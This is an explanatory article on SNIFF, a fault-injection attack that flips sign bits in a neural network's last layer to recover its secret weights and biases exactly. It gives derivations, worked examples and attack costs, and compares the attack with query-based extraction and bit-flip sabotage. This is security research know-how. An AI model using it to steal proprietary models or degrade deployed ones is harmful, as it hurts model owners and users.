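# Recovering neural network parameters exactly by flipping signs during computation

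## Networks, number formats and deliberate faults

A sign-bit flip fault is a deliberate disturbance of a running computer that inverts the bit holding a number's sign, so that a value x becomes −x. An attacker can use such faults to recover a neural network's secret parameters. The attacker runs the network twice on the same input, once undisturbed (the clean run) and once with a single sign flipped during the computation (the faulted run), then calculates the parameter behind the flipped value from the two outputs. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), short for "sign bit flip fault", introduced the method and proved it exact for one common kind of image classifier. Companies keep parameters secret because the training data can be scarce and expensive, and anyone who copies the parameters gets the product without paying for that data.

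### How a network turns numbers into probabilities

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples.

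The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. Suppose that n numbers, the features I_1 to I_n, enter this layer and that there are m classes. The neuron for class j then computes

y_j = b_j + I_1 w_1j + I_2 w_2j + … + I_n w_nj

where b_j is its bias and w_ij is the weight that connects feature i to class j. Each term I_i w_ij is a product in the sense used from here on. The result y_j is the logit of class j, a raw score that can take any value. A function called softmax turns the m logits into probabilities:

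z_j = exp(y_j) / (exp(y_1) + exp(y_2) + … + exp(y_m))

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities that add up to one. Every logit appears in that sum, so changing one logit changes all m probabilities.

Suppose a layer has two features, I_1 = 2 and I_2 = 1, and three classes. If the first class has weights 0.5 and 0.7 and a bias of 0.3, its products are 1.0 and 0.7 and its logit is 2.0. If the other two logits are 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Flipping the sign of the first product lowers the first logit by twice that product, from 2.0 to 0, and the probabilities become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The network now picks the second class, so the fault has caused an error. The size of the change also carries information about the weight 0.5.

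### Public layers and a private last layer

Training a large image classifier from scratch takes a great deal of data, so developers often start from a network that someone else has trained and published. In this approach, called transfer learning, the published network is the teacher and the new one is the student. The relevant variant here is what Breier and colleagues call a deep-layer feature extractor. The developer copies every layer of the teacher except the last, freezes the copied weights at their published values, and trains a new last layer on private data. This variant suits a new task that closely resembles the old one. When the tasks differ more, developers retrain several or all of the layers, so more of the student is private.

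Because only the student's last layer was retrained, an attacker can download the teacher, feed it an image and compute the features I_1 to I_n that enter that layer. The student outputs the probabilities z_j for the same image, so only the last layer's weights w_ij and biases b_j are unknown.

Breier and colleagues built their test cases from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They replaced the last layer with ten neurons and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the new layer receives 2,048 features, so it has 20,480 weights and 10 biases. The frozen layers hold more than 23 million parameters, all public. The older VGG-16 passes 25,088 features to its private last layer, which has about 250,000 weights.

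### How a computer stores a sign

The number format determines whether flipping one bit turns x into −x. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) compares four common formats for network weights, two floating-point and two integer.

Floating-point numbers follow the IEEE 754 standard, a binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit float has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a number e, and 23 bits for the fraction m. Its value, for ordinary numbers, is

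(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

The 16-bit format has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and the 64-bit format has 11 and 52. In all these formats the sign bit affects only the factor (−1)^s, so flipping it negates the number exactly. The effect of flipping any other bit depends on its position. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping a bit in the lower part of the fraction changes this number by less than one part in ten thousand, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2^125.

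Small devices often store weights as integers, because integer arithmetic is faster and uses less energy. Quantization, the conversion to integers, divides each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result. The integers are usually in two's complement, a format in which the top bit has a negative place value. In an 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Setting the top bit of 5 therefore gives −128 + 5 = −123, not −5. *SANAI* (2026), a work on protecting quantized networks against bit flips, states the general rule that flipping bit j changes the integer by 2^j, so flipping the top bit moves the weight by half its range. The top bit shows whether the number is negative, but flipping it does not negate the number, and the recovery formula in its original form assumes exact negation.

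| Format | Range | The number 5 after a flip of the top bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | about ±3.4 × 10^38 | −5 |
| 16-bit float | about ±6.55 × 10^4 | −5 |
| 8-bit integer | −128 to 127 | −123 |
| 4-bit integer | −8 to 7 | −3 |

### Making a computer err on purpose

Fault injection means disturbing a device while it computes, so that it produces a wrong intermediate value or skips a step. Breier, Jap and colleagues describe four main families, as does *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025). A clock or voltage glitch briefly upsets the timing signal or power supply of the whole chip, and usually disrupts the order of instructions more than the data. An electromagnetic pulse induces stray currents in one region of the circuit. A laser aimed at a chip with its packaging removed can flip individual bits. Rowhammer needs no equipment, only a program that reads one row of memory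 so often that neighboring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip.

Analyzing a fault attack requires a fault model, which is an assumption about what the disturbance does to a value. In weaker models, a byte changes unpredictably or the processor skips an instruction. The sign-flip method relies on the most demanding model in the literature, in which the attacker flips one chosen bit.

The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. The fault can target a neuron's inputs, weights, products, bias, sum or activation function. Flipping the sign of an input, a weight or their product gives the same result, since (−I)w, I(−w) and −(Iw) are equal. However, flipping an input when the previous layer writes it out affects every neuron of the last layer, so the flip must happen at the multiplication to affect only one. A corrupted weight in memory stays corrupted until something rewrites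 it, whereas a corrupted intermediate value is gone by the next run.

### From ciphers to networks

Cryptographers thought of learning secrets from computing errors more than twenty years before anyone tried it on a neural network. *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), first presented in short form in 1997, showed that a single erroneous signature is enough to break one common implementation of the RSA signature scheme. *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1997) extended the approach to ciphers in which sender and receiver share a key. The attacker obtains a correct and a faulty encryption and links the difference between them to hypotheses about the key, as *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) explains.

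The early attacks soon needed fewer faulty ciphertexts. Biham and Shamir had announced an attack on DES, the standard cipher of the time, that used 200 ciphertexts with one-bit errors. Anderson and Kuhn described an attack in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* that needed fewer than ten, using a kind of fault that attackers had already produced in real smartcards. They also mention that Biham and Shamir had extended their method to ciphers of unknown structure. That extension is perhaps the closest precedent for the later work on networks.

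The first fault attacks on networks aimed to change their output, not to recover their parameters. *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) sought to make a classifier give wrong answers. According to Dumont and colleagues, one of its two attacks changes a single bias, and the other uses gradients (the sensitivity of the output to each parameter) to choose which weights to alter. The second needs hundreds of faults on a typical network, and Liu and colleagues tested both only in simulation. In 2018 a group that included Breier used a laser to disturb activation functions on a microcontroller, again to change the output.

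*SNIFF* uses faults to recover a network's weights, as cryptographers had used them to recover keys. The network's output probabilities take the place of the ciphertext. The mathematics is easier than for a cipher, which is built to scramble its input, because a network's last layer is a sum followed by softmax and can be solved directly for the unknown. Breier, Jap and colleagues describe their attack as the first use of fault injection to extract a model.

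The attack assumes that a company sells devices running a proprietary classifier, made by transfer learning from a public network, and that the adversary legally buys a few of them. The adversary can then choose the inputs, run them as often as needed, read the output probabilities and disturb the hardware. The goal is to copy the model onto many other devices without paying for a license. The scenario excludes remote users of an online service because they normally cannot flip a chosen bit in the provider's machine.

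### Reading a network and damaging one

Wang and colleagues divide fault attacks on machine learning into those that cause misclassification and those that recover parameters. Most of the literature on bit flips concerns misclassification, and its results on sign flips are easy to misread as evidence for or against parameter recovery.

Hong and colleagues measured how much one flipped bit in a stored weight can reduce a network's accuracy. They flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, in eight small networks for recognizing handwritten digits. In seven of the eight, between 45 and 51 percent of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. Nearly all the harmful bits were exponent bits. Sign flips did little because most weights lie between −1 and 1, so flipping the sign changes a weight by at most two, whereas flipping an exponent bit can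 make it extremely large.

That finding comes from only some of the study's 19 networks. Testing every bit of VGG-16 would have taken about 942 days on the available machines, so Hong and colleagues tested only exponent bits in the larger networks. They left open whether some sign bits in a large network might be dangerous.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *No Data, No Optimization*, flipped sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers. Even 100,000 random flips often had no noticeable effect, but two well-chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8 percent, and ten cut accuracy by more than 60 percent in 43 of the 48 networks. Their method flips the largest weights in the first few layers. A sign flip changes a weight θ by −2θ, and a second-order approximation puts the resulting rise in the network's error at about 2θ²H, where H measures how sharply the error curves in the direction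 of that weight. The harm therefore grows with the square of the weight, and a few unusually large weights account for most of it. In image networks, spreading the flips over different filters (small groups of weights that detect one visual pattern) also increases the damage, since two flips in the same filter can partly cancel. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips lowered accuracy by 81 percent, but adding a third in the same filter as the second reduced the drop to 47 percent.

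The published version, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2026), extends the result to language models. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model, from 78 percent to zero on 50 mathematics problems. Exponent flips were even more destructive in language models, as the 2019 study would suggest. The two studies mostly agree, because the typical sign flip is harmless and Hong and colleagues had no reason to come across the rare exceptions in networks that small.

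These results do not show how much a flip reveals, because a flip that leaves the chosen class unchanged can still shift the probabilities measurably, and recovering a parameter depends only on that shift. The preferred targets also differ. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image network, Galil and colleagues found that one flip in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 94 percent, while five flips in the last ten reduced it by less than 0.2 percent. *SNIFF* targets the last layer. An attacker who ranks weights by size must also be able to read them already, which the buyer of a locked device cannot do.

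## What "exact" means and why ordinary queries fall short of it

Breier and colleagues describe their method as the first to achieve exact extraction of a neural network. The term comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which sorts attacks into four grades by how closely the copy must match the original. The paper also explains why an attacker who only sends inputs and reads outputs cannot reach the highest grade.

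### Four grades of extraction

- Exact extraction: the copy has the same architecture as the original and the same value for every parameter.
- Functionally equivalent extraction: the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.
- Fidelity extraction: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues count it as agreement when both networks pick the same class.
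- Task accuracy extraction: the copy picks the correct class as often as possible, whether or not the original does.

A classifier with a single input x is enough to show how the grades differ. Suppose it computes the score 2·ReLU(3x) − 6 and answers yes when the score is positive, which happens when x is above 1. Suppose also that the correct answer is yes only when x is above 1.2, so the classifier is wrong between 1 and 1.2.

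| Network | Score | Score at x = 2 | Answer at x = 1.1 | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(3x) − 6 | 6 | yes (wrong) | |
| Copy A | 1·ReLU(6x) − 6 | 6 | yes (wrong) | functionally equivalent |
| Copy B | 1·ReLU(x) − 1 | 1 | yes (wrong) | fidelity |
| Copy C | 1·ReLU(x) − 1.2 | 0.8 | no (correct) | task accuracy |

Copy A has different weights from the original but always produces the same score. Copy B always gives the same answer as the original but with a different score. Copy C is more accurate than the original, which makes it less faithful, because a faithful copy has to repeat the original's mistakes.

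An attacker who wants a free product needs only task accuracy, while one who wants to study a network in order to fool it needs fidelity. Breier and colleagues also see value in an exact copy because adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misjudge them, often lie very close to the boundary between two classes, so small errors in the parameters matter. For ordinary use, parameters correct to two decimal places were enough to match the original's test accuracy in all the networks they compared. They treat this as functional equivalence, but by the definitions above, equal test accuracy is evidence only of task accuracy.

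Training a new network on the original's answers does not produce a functionally equivalent copy. Jagielski and colleagues measured how close such training can get on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They gave the copies the same random starting weights and order of examples as the original, so the training runs differed only through small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Copy and original agreed on 93.7 percent of the test images and 65.7 percent of inputs made of random noise. Computing the parameters directly works better. Their attack using this method on networks with one hidden layer reproduced the original's choice on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits for the smaller networks, and on all but two for networks with 100,000 parameters.

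### The argument against exact extraction

Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a "strawman", the strongest goal an attacker could have but an impossible one for many kinds of network. If two parameter settings produce the same output on every input, an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. Any fixed procedure that gets one setting right will get the other wrong, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it uses. The attacker can at most find the set of all parameter settings that compute the same function, and any choice within that set is arbitrary.

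Functional equivalence is therefore the hardest goal such an attacker can pursue, and in the worst case even that takes too many queries to be feasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks whose output is zero except inside one small box of inputs. A query outside the box rules out only one of its possible locations. If each input can take p values, a network with 3k hidden neurons can require on the order of p^k queries. For 8-bit pixels and 30 neurons, that is 256^10, or about 10^24. Practical attacks rely on assumptions that exclude such networks.

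Later work on extraction by queries has mostly accepted the weaker goal. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the target as an equivalent network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) aims to recover parameters "up to transformations that preserve its observable behavior". *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) does the same for a transformer block, the unit from which language models are built. Such a block multiplies two weight matrices together, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output. Zheng and colleagues therefore recover only the product, not the individual matrices.

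### Changes to the parameters that leave the output alone

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these changes, known as symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is reordering. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so two hidden neurons can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Take a network that computes

3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 1)

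At x = 2, the first neuron contributes 3 × 5 = 15 and the second contributes 5 × 1 = 5, for a total of 20. Listing the second neuron first rearranges the weights but gives the same output, 5 + 15 = 20. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Reordering leaves the output unchanged for any activation function, provided all neurons in the layer use the same one.

ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ, leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(λs) = λ·ReLU(s). With λ = 4, the first neuron above becomes 0.75·ReLU(8x + 4). At x = 2 it contributes 0.75 × 20 = 15, as before. A negative λ can change the output. For example, λ = −1 makes the neuron's sum −5, which ReLU turns into zero. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*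 (2026) points out that the symmetry also fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, because their outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs.

Since λ can be any positive number, each hidden neuron adds one continuous quantity that cannot be determined from the outputs. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the number of independent directions in which the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, so its function can vary in only seven directions.

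Some ReLU networks have further redundancies. The neurons ReLU(0·x − 1) and ReLU(0·x − 2) both output zero for every x, so queries cannot distinguish a bias of −1 from a bias of −2. Such dead neurons can be removed, but Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks that have no superfluous neurons but whose parameters can still change, in ways other than reordering and scaling, without affecting the function.

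The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, has a sign symmetry rather than a scaling symmetry. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. At x = 2, the neuron 3·tanh(0.5x) contributes 3 × 0.7616 = 2.285, and −3·tanh(−0.5x) contributes the same. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one would change the contribution to 1.5·tanh(x), which is 1.446 at that input.

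For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering and sign reversal are the only symmetries, as long as no neuron is redundant. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) spell out that condition in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*. Every neuron must have at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons may have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. The equivalent settings then form a finite list, with about 3.7 billion entries for ten neurons, and no continuous unknowns remain. The result carries over to the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), although reversing a neuron's signs then also requires a change to the next layer's bias.

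The last symmetry comes from softmax. Choose any number d_i for each feature and any number c, and change the last layer's parameters as follows for every class j:

w_ij → w_ij + d_i,  b_j → b_j + c

Every logit then changes by the same amount, s = c + I_1 d_1 + … + I_n d_n. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(s), which cancels between numerator and denominator. In the earlier example with features 2 and 1, the logits were 2, 1 and 0. Adding 0.3 to the first feature's weight in all three classes and subtracting 1 from all three biases changes the logits to 1.6, 0.6 and −0.4. The probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but the first weight has changed from 0.5 to 0.8.

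This shift symmetry leaves n + 1 numbers undetermined, one for each feature and one for the biases. In the ResNet-50 student with ten classes, that is 2,049 numbers in a layer of 20,490 parameters. Their values may have little to do with what the network learned. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that if training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the sum of one feature's weights over all classes keeps its starting value, which is usually random. In real training the sums do change, partly because of weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks them by pulling all weights toward zero.

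### The last layer on its own

The impossibility argument concerns whole networks, whereas Breier and colleagues need to recover only a last layer whose input features the attacker can compute. Most of the symmetries do not apply there. The public layers output the features in a fixed order, so the attacker knows which weight belongs to which feature. Halving a feature's weights would require doubling the feature to keep the output the same, but the feature's value is already known. The sign symmetry of tanh does not apply either, because the last layer's sums go straight into softmax.

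A short calculation shows that only the shift remains. Dividing the probabilities of two classes j and k cancels the softmax denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

ln(z_j / z_k) = y_j − y_k = (b_j − b_k) + I_1 (w_1j − w_1k) + … + I_n (w_nj − w_nk)

The attacker knows the left side and all the features, so each clean run gives a linear equation in the differences between the two classes' parameters. With enough inputs whose features vary independently, the attacker can solve for every such difference. Any other parameters that give the same outputs must have the same differences. They can therefore differ from the original ones only by an amount d_i added to every class's weight for feature i and a constant c added to every class's bias.

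The result is different for two-class classifiers with a single output neuron, which passes its sum y through a sigmoid to give the probability z of one class. The log-odds ln(z/(1 − z)) equal y, so each clean run gives a linear equation in the weights and the bias, and enough clean runs can determine them all. Suppose there is one feature, and the output is 0.690 when the feature is 1 and 0.858 when it is 3. The log-odds are 0.80 and 1.80, so the weight is 0.5 and the bias is 0.3. A two-class softmax layer can compute the same probabilities, but it stores two sets of weights, and only the difference between them affects the output.

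Exposed logits also remove the ambiguity if the attacker knows the features, because each logit is a linear function of them. Jagielski and colleagues solve for the last layer of their networks this way once they have recovered the first. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) considers an attacker who sees the logits but does not know the features, and recovers the last layer only up to an unknown linear transformation. An attacker who sees only the chosen class learns less than one who sees probabilities. Ito and colleagues note that labels also hide any positive factor common to all the logits.

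An attacker who knows the features can therefore recover the last layer exactly from clean queries if the output is a single sigmoid or the logits themselves, but needs something more if it is softmax. The claim to be first needs the same qualification, because Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues had already reported that ordinary queries can reveal the exact coefficients of a linear classifier (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). Breier and colleagues acknowledge that access to logits is a stronger assumption than access to softmax outputs. Softmax removes the logits' common level, which the attacker needs to determine the shift.

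A sign flip supplies the missing information because it changes only one class's logit. In the three-class example, first weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give identical clean outputs. Flipping the first product of the first class gives probabilities of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212 when the weight is 0.5. When the weight is 0.8, the same flip lowers that class's logit from 1.6 to −1.6 and gives 0.075, 0.676 and 0.249. The impossibility argument does not cover this attacker, who sees more than the network's normal outputs.

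### Three senses of "exact"

A recovery formula is exact in real arithmetic if it returns the true parameter when every number has unlimited precision. *SNIFF* proves exact recovery in this sense. Breier and colleagues say that recovering the exact value requires arbitrary precision, and their experiments with 64-bit floats left errors of up to 10^−13. Zheng and colleagues likewise assume exact outputs in their theoretical analysis, but their experiments use outputs rounded to between 64 and 16 bits.

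A stricter standard is bit-for-bit equality, where the recovered parameter is stored as the same bits as the original. A formula that is exact in real arithmetic can miss this standard on a computer, because an error as small as 10^−13 changes the last bits of a typical 64-bit weight. If all the parameters match bit for bit, the copy should behave identically to the original when run with the same software on the same hardware.

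Two networks can also compute the same function with different parameters, as with the weights of 0.5 and 0.8 above. Authors sometimes use "exactly" in this looser sense. Jagielski and colleagues write that their direct attack recovers the weights of a two-layer network "exactly", although their own taxonomy classifies the attack as functionally equivalent extraction. The recovered weights match the originals only up to reordering and scaling, with an average error of about 10^−6 in the first layer.

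## How one flipped sign reveals one parameter

To recover the weight w_ij, the attacker flips the sign of the product I_i w_ij during one run and compares the probability of class j with its value in a clean run on the same input. If the clean probability is z_j and the faulted one is z~_j, the weight is

w_ij = (1 / (2 I_i)) × ln[(1/z~_j − 1) / (1/z_j − 1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. To recover a bias, the attacker flips the sign of b_j itself, and I_i drops out of the formula:

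b_j = (1/2) × ln[(1/z~_j − 1) / (1/z_j − 1)]

Neither formula includes any other weight or bias, or the probability of any other class. Recovering one weight therefore takes the same two readings whether the layer has three classes or a thousand.

### Why the unknown parameters cancel

Raw probabilities are awkward to compare because the same change in a logit shifts a probability a lot near one half but hardly at all near zero or one. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of a class are its probability z divided by the combined probability of all the other classes, z/(1 − z), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 0.75 means odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.10.

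Let B stand for the sum of exp(y_k) over every class k except j. The softmax probability of class j is then

z_j = exp(y_j) / (exp(y_j) + B)

and the other classes share the remainder, 1 − z_j = B / (exp(y_j) + B). Dividing the first expression by the second removes the common denominator, so the odds are exp(y_j)/B. Taking the logarithm gives

ln(z_j / (1 − z_j)) = y_j − ln B

The log-odds of class j are thus its logit y_j minus a term that depends only on the other classes' logits. If y_j rises by 1 and the other logits don't change, the log-odds rise by exactly 1, whatever their starting value.

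The logit is itself a sum, and the product I_i w_ij is one of its terms. Let A stand for all the other terms, including the bias, so that y_j = A + I_i w_ij. The fault changes the plus sign to a minus sign, which lowers the logit by 2 I_i w_ij. The product enters only the neuron for class j, so the other logits keep their values and B does not change. The log-odds in the two runs are

clean: A + I_i w_ij − ln B

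faulted: A − I_i w_ij − ln B

Subtracting the second line from the first removes A and ln B and leaves 2 I_i w_ij. Dividing by 2 I_i gives the weight. The formula at the start of the section is the same subtraction in different notation. The expression 1/z − 1 equals (1 − z)/z, the reciprocal of the odds, so dividing its faulted value by its clean value gives exp(2 I_i w_ij).

A and B contain nearly everything the attacker does not know. In the ResNet-50 student with ten classes, A depends on 2,048 secret parameters (2,047 weights and a bias) and B on another 18,441. Each parameter's contribution is the same in both runs, so the attacker can find the one remaining weight without knowing any of the others.

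The subtraction also shows how a fault resolves the shift symmetry. A sign flip moves the product to the opposite side of zero, so the size of the change depends on the product's distance from zero, while clean outputs depend only on how the product compares with those of the other classes. In the earlier example, where the first weight could be 0.5 or 0.8, the flip lowers the log-odds of the first class by 2.0 or 3.2, respectively. Dividing that drop by 2 I_1 = 4 gives the weight.

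### A worked example

Take a last layer with two features, I_1 = 2 and I_2 = 0.5, and three classes. The first class has weights 0.3 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1. Its products are 0.6 and −0.2, and its logit is

y_1 = 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5

The other two logits are 0 and −0.5. The attacker knows the two features but none of the weights, biases or logits.

In the clean run, the exponentials of the three logits are 1.648721, 1 and 0.606531, which add up to 3.255252. The first class therefore has probability z_1 = 1.648721 / 3.255252 = 0.506480. The attacker calculates 1/z_1 − 1 = 0.97441 from this output.

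The attacker now runs the same input again and flips the first product from 0.6 to −0.6. The logit falls to 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.7, and its exponential to 0.496585. The other two exponentials are the same as before, so the new total is 2.103116 and the probability is z~_1 = 0.236119. This gives 1/z~_1 − 1 = 3.23516. The ratio of the two results is

3.23516 / 0.97441 = 3.32012 = exp(1.2)

The logarithm is 1.2, and dividing it by 2 I_1 = 4 gives the weight, 0.3.

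Two more faults recover the rest of the first class's parameters. Each uses the same clean probability.

| Flipped value | Faulted y_1 | Faulted probability | Ratio | Logarithm | Divisor | Recovered parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first product, 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.236119 | 3.32012 | 1.2 | 4 | weight 0.3 |
| second product, −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.604900 | 0.67032 | −0.4 | 1 | weight −0.4 |
| bias, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.456590 | 1.22140 | 0.2 | 2 | bias 0.1 |

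The second product is negative, so flipping it raises the logit and the probability. The ratio is then below 1, its logarithm is negative, and the formula gives the weight with the correct sign. When the feature is positive, the weight always has the opposite sign to the change in probability. If the weight is zero, the flip doesn't change the output, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula correctly gives zero.

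Changing another class's logit illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the second logit is 3 instead of 0. The first class then has a clean probability of 0.073799, and flipping the sign of its first product lowers that to 0.023436. The drop is about 0.05, compared with 0.27 before, but the ratio in the formula is still 3.32012 and the recovered weight is still 0.3.

In a faulted run, the probabilities of the other classes change even though their logits do not. In the original example, they rise from 0.307196 and 0.186324 to 0.475485 and 0.288396, because softmax probabilities sum to 1 and the first class's probability fell. Both grow by a factor of 1.548, so their ratio stays at 1.649, as expected when neither logit has changed.

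The same calculation works for other kinds of output. If the device reveals logits, the attacker can skip the logarithm and subtract the faulted logit from the clean one to get 2 I_i w_ij. The calculation also works for a two-class classifier with a single sigmoid output, because the sigmoid equals exp(y) / (exp(y) + 1), the softmax expression with B = 1. In both cases, however, clean queries are enough, so the attacker doesn't need faults.

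### The two theorems and their proof

Breier and colleagues state the result as two theorems, one for biases and one for weights. In the notation used here, they are:

- Theorem 1: for any class j and any input, if a fault flips the sign of b_j, then b_j = (1/2) ln[(1/z~_j − 1) / (1/z_j − 1)].
- Theorem 2: for any feature i, any class j and any non-vanishing input for i, if a fault flips the sign of I_i w_ij, then w_ij = (1/(2 I_i)) ln[(1/z~_j − 1) / (1/z_j − 1)].

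An input is non-vanishing for feature i if I_i is not zero. Theorem 2 requires such an input because a zero feature makes the product zero whatever the weight is, and because the formula divides by I_i. Theorem 1 has no such restriction because a bias behaves like a weight whose feature always equals 1. Setting I_i = 1 in the second formula therefore gives the first.

The proof of Theorem 2 works with reciprocals of the probabilities. With A and B as above, the clean probability satisfies

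1/z_j − 1 = exp(−I_i w_ij) × B / exp(A)

and the faulted one satisfies

1/z~_j − 1 = exp(I_i w_ij) × B / exp(A)

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels B / exp(A) and leaves exp(2 I_i w_ij). Taking the logarithm and dividing by 2 I_i completes the proof. For Theorem 1, b_j replaces I_i w_ij, and A becomes the sum of all the products.

The division and the logarithm are always defined in real arithmetic. Exponentials are positive, so with at least two classes every softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Both 1/z_j − 1 and 1/z~_j − 1 are therefore positive, and so is their ratio.

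The proofs printed in the 2020 version contain a small slip. They correctly define B as the sum of the exponentials of the other classes, but then equate it with z_j − exp(y_j), which subtracts an exponential from a probability. The subtraction should start from the full sum of exponentials:

B = [exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_m)] − exp(y_j)

In the worked example, the correct expression gives 3.255252 − 1.648721 = 1.606531. The printed one gives 0.506480 − 1.648721 = −1.142241, which cannot be a sum of exponentials because it is negative. The error doesn't affect the later steps, which all use B as the sum over the other classes.

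The theorems hold for any weights and biases, however the developer trained the layer. The experiments use image networks, but the theorems apply to any last layer with a softmax output and inputs the attacker can compute, whether those inputs come from images, sound or text. The result is an exact identity, so the attacker does not have to train a copy, start from a guess or search through candidates, as the hypothesis testing in fault attacks on ciphers often requires.

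### Which values the fault can hit

Breier and colleagues consider sign flips on a product and on a bias. Flipping the feature or the weight at the multiplication has the same effect as flipping the product, so the attacker uses the same formula without knowing which of the three values the fault hit. The experiments in *SNIFF* simulated the faults and used a flipped weight to represent all three. For a bias, the attacker can flip only one value, because the neuron adds the bias to the sum without multiplying it.

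The formula fails if the feature changes sign before all the neurons read it, because B then differs between the two runs and no longer cancels.

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues summarize the earlier method as flipping the sign bits of "activations", a term that usually means the outputs of neurons. The wording matters because the activations entering the last layer are the shared features, whereas the theorems concern either a product inside one neuron or that neuron's bias.

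If the fault instead flipped the sign of the neuron's finished sum, the logit would change from y_j to −y_j. The log-odds would fall by 2y_j, and half of that fall would be the logit itself. In the worked example, the attacker would learn that y_1 is 0.5 but not that it is the sum of 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2. To obtain a single weight directly, the fault has to act before the neuron adds the products.

### How many faults and runs the attack takes

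A layer with n features and m classes has mn weights and m biases. Breier and colleagues count one fault and two runs for each parameter, so recovering the whole layer takes m(n + 1) faults and 2m(n + 1) runs. The attacker can find suitable inputs without adding to these counts by passing candidate images through the public network on another computer and checking which features are nonzero.

The count of two runs per parameter assumes a separate clean run for each faulted run, but the formula doesn't require this. The output of a clean run depends only on the input and the parameters, so faulted runs on the same input can share one clean run. The three faults in the table above, for example, all used the clean probability 0.506480.

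One clean run can also serve every class, because it returns all m probabilities. Suppose the second class in the worked example has a first weight of 0.1. Its first product is 0.2, and flipping it lowers the second logit from 0 to −0.4. The probability of the second class falls from 0.307196 to 0.229124, which gives an odds ratio of 1.4918, or exp(0.4). Dividing 0.4 by 4 recovers the weight, 0.1. B differs here because it includes the first class and excludes the second, but it is still the same in the clean and faulted runs.

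If one input makes every feature nonzero, the attacker therefore needs one clean run, mn faulted runs for the weights and m for the biases:

mn + m + 1 runs in all

The small layer in the example has six weights and three biases, so the attack takes 10 runs instead of 18. If the attacker needs k inputs to cover all the features, the total is mn + m + k runs. For large layers, sharing clean runs nearly halves the number of runs. The table applies both counts to five of the networks that *SNIFF* tested, each with ten classes.

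| Network | Features | Faults | Runs with separate clean runs | Runs with one shared clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 10,250 | 20,500 | 10,251 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 20,490 | 40,980 | 20,491 |
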